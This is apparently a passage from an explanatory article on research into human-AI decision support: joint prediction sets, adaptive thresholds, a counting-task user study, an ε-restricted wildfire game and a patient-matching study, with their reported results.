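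Noorani and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-16H with a VGG-19 classifier. They set the AI-only method to the same coverage as the joint method, so that the two could differ only in set size.

| Noise level ω | Labels proposed | Coverage of the proposal | Coverage of the joint set | Average size of the joint set | Average size, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 92.6% | 97.6% | 1.43 | 2.27 |
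| 95 | 2 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| 125 | 1 | 72.5% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 125 | 2 | 80.1% | 90.2% | 1.49 | 1.65 |

With two proposed labels, the joint sets are both smaller than the proposals and more likely to contain the true label. The two requirements account for the coverage. At ω = 125, the AI had to keep 95% of the correct labels in the proposals and recover 70% of those missing, and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 is 0.90. (The paper lists 0.70 as δ, but its results fit only if 0.70 is the recovery rate.)

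The "person" in this test is closer to a small committee, because each proposal consists of the labels that several people gave the image most often. A single person's proposals would have been worse, especially at the highest noise level.

The method also worked on synthetic patient records, where a rule-based program replaced the doctor and proposed one diagnosis. The proposals shortened the sets much more when the AI was weak. With GPT-4o, the weaker of two language models, the joint sets averaged 2.84 diagnoses at 90% coverage, compared with 4.64 at 88% for the model alone. With GPT-5, the joint sets averaged 1.59 diagnoses and the model alone 1.76, both at 91% coverage.

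The output in every test is a set, so someone has to choose a label from it. Noorani and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of that choice, and the limit on harm doesn't keep it from falling. If the true label is cat, the person who proposed {cat, deer} might have chosen cat on their own but switch to dog after seeing the AI add it.

### Proposals over several rounds

People may also change what they propose once they learn what the AI is good at. A doctor might offer shorter lists for diseases the AI recognises well, so the calibration cases would no longer resemble the new ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore give a second version that adjusts the thresholds after each case, once the true label is known. If the person proposed the true label, the threshold b rises by η(1 − ε) when the AI dropped it and falls by ηε when the AI kept it, where η is a chosen step size. With ε = 0.05,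 one error raises b as much as 19 successes lower it, so over time the error rate settles near one in 20. The threshold a changes in the same way when the person missed the true label.

In a 2026 follow-up, Noorani and colleagues extend this to conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set and writes a message, and the AI replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop. The thresholds change only after the problem's answer is known.

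What counts as harm is less obvious when there are several rounds. A designer might require the AI to keep a correct answer that the person has in the current round, has held for two rounds running, or has mentioned at any point. The method lets the designer set such a rule and keeps the average rate of violations after T problems to at most a target plus a margin of (1 + η)/(ηT). With η = 0.05, that margin is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 problems. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the person behaves.

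The researchers tested the method with 50 people who each completed 20 counting tasks. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, analysed a noisy version of the picture and offered its own set of numbers. Participants then saw the picture again for half a second, revised their range, received another set from the AI and gave a final range.

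The AI's sets influenced people. In one version of the system, participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI made no harm error and 35.3% of the time when it did. In another version, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI included it and in 6.4% when it didn't, so they still missed it in most trials where the AI included it.

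The pictures may explain part of these differences, since a picture that misleads the AI may also make people less sure of a correct guess. Random assignment gives better evidence that the AI itself matters. Participants whose AI was allowed harm errors in up to 30% of cases abandoned right answers more often than those whose AI had a 5% limit. But each version had only about 17 participants, and each final answer was still a range of three numbers rather than a single count.

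### Narrowing the moves in a wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* applies the strict system to a game in which each choice affects what happens next. A fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to healthy tiles nearby. A tile that the player doesn't put out burns for three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

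The AI agent is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. It estimates how well the game will go after each possible move. The system rescales these estimates so that the best move has a value of 1 and the worst 0. The player may choose only moves within ε of the best. If five burning tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0, then ε = 0.10 leaves two choices and ε = 0.15 leaves three. At ε = 0 the player almost always has to follow the agent, and at ε = 1 the player can choose any move. The best ε therefore does at least as well as either extreme, as with sets of labels.

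The designer has to watch people play to find the best ε. The bandit algorithm for labels could use one answer to infer what would have happened at many other thresholds, but this is much harder in a game, where a different move changes the rest of the game. The researchers instead make sure that similar values of ε give similar results. Before each move, the system adds a small random bonus to the value of every move except the best. A move just outside the limit is then sometimes included, so raising ε slightly makes that move a little more likely to appear instead of adding it every time.

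This lets the search narrow down the range in steps:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 in half, and have people play several games at the midpoint of each half, ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75.
2. Drop any part whose average result is far below the best one.
3. Split the remaining parts in half and test their midpoints with more games.
4. Repeat until the planned number of games runs out.

The proof that this search works requires a limit on how quickly the average result can change with ε. With the study's settings, the researchers prove a limit of over a million points per unit of ε, which is useless in a game with 100 tiles, so they used 150 instead. In replays of recorded games, the search found the best ε and needed fewer games than testing evenly spaced values. But their illustrated example used 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so it had to reuse recorded results.

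The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each, and tested about 40 values of ε with 400 games at each. They chose mostly values below 0.3 because simulated players, built with the help of a pilot with 30 volunteers, had done best in that range.

With the best ε, people using the system did 29.65% better on average than people playing freely and 2.31% better than the agent. The result measures tiles lost to the fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these percentages probably describe reductions in losses. On that reading, if people playing freely lost 100 tiles over several games, the agent would lose about 72 and people using the system about 70.

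In this measured case of complementarity, people improved on an AI agent that was far stronger than they were, although they had no information about the game that the agent lacked. The best results came at ε of about 0.1, where players could choose only among moves that the agent rated almost equally. The agent's estimates were presumably good enough to rule out bad moves but too rough to rank the best ones reliably.

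The lead over the agent is small and may be partly due to chance, because the researchers chose the best ε using the same games from which they report the result. However, the average result was better than the agent's at several values of ε, and the difference was statistically significant between 0.08 and 0.12 (p = 0.01). The researchers acknowledge that a toy game may not represent real decisions, and that a different ε for each situation might work better.

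### Fixing part of the answer in matching tasks

An algorithm can also make some decisions in a task itself and leave the rest entirely to a person. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) combines this approach with prediction sets to label cells by type, giving experts sets only for the cells that the system defers to them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to matching, without prediction sets.

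The study's 800 participants assigned 20 patients to ten appointment slots, two per slot, so that as many as possible would attend. The algorithm first matched the patients it was most confident about, and the participant had two minutes to place the rest. The researchers varied the number left to the participant from five to all 20, and used a bandit algorithm to find the best number.

On average, results were best when the algorithm placed only two patients and the person placed 18. The study gave people an advantage by design, because they saw each patient's actual chance of attending each slot, while the algorithm had only an average for that type of patient. People were therefore stronger than the algorithm, unlike in the wildfire game.

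The best division also depended on the person. The most accurate 40% of participants did best with no help from the algorithm. The middle 20% did best when they placed 15 patients. For the least accurate 40%, the best number was 18 if the researchers assigned any unplaced patients at random, but 10 if they left those patients without an appointment.

The two-minute time limit probably explains much of the algorithm's benefit. Participants left more patients unplaced when they had more to place themselves, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that those who finished every task came close to the best possible result even when they had to place all 20. With more time, the other participants might not have needed the algorithm either.
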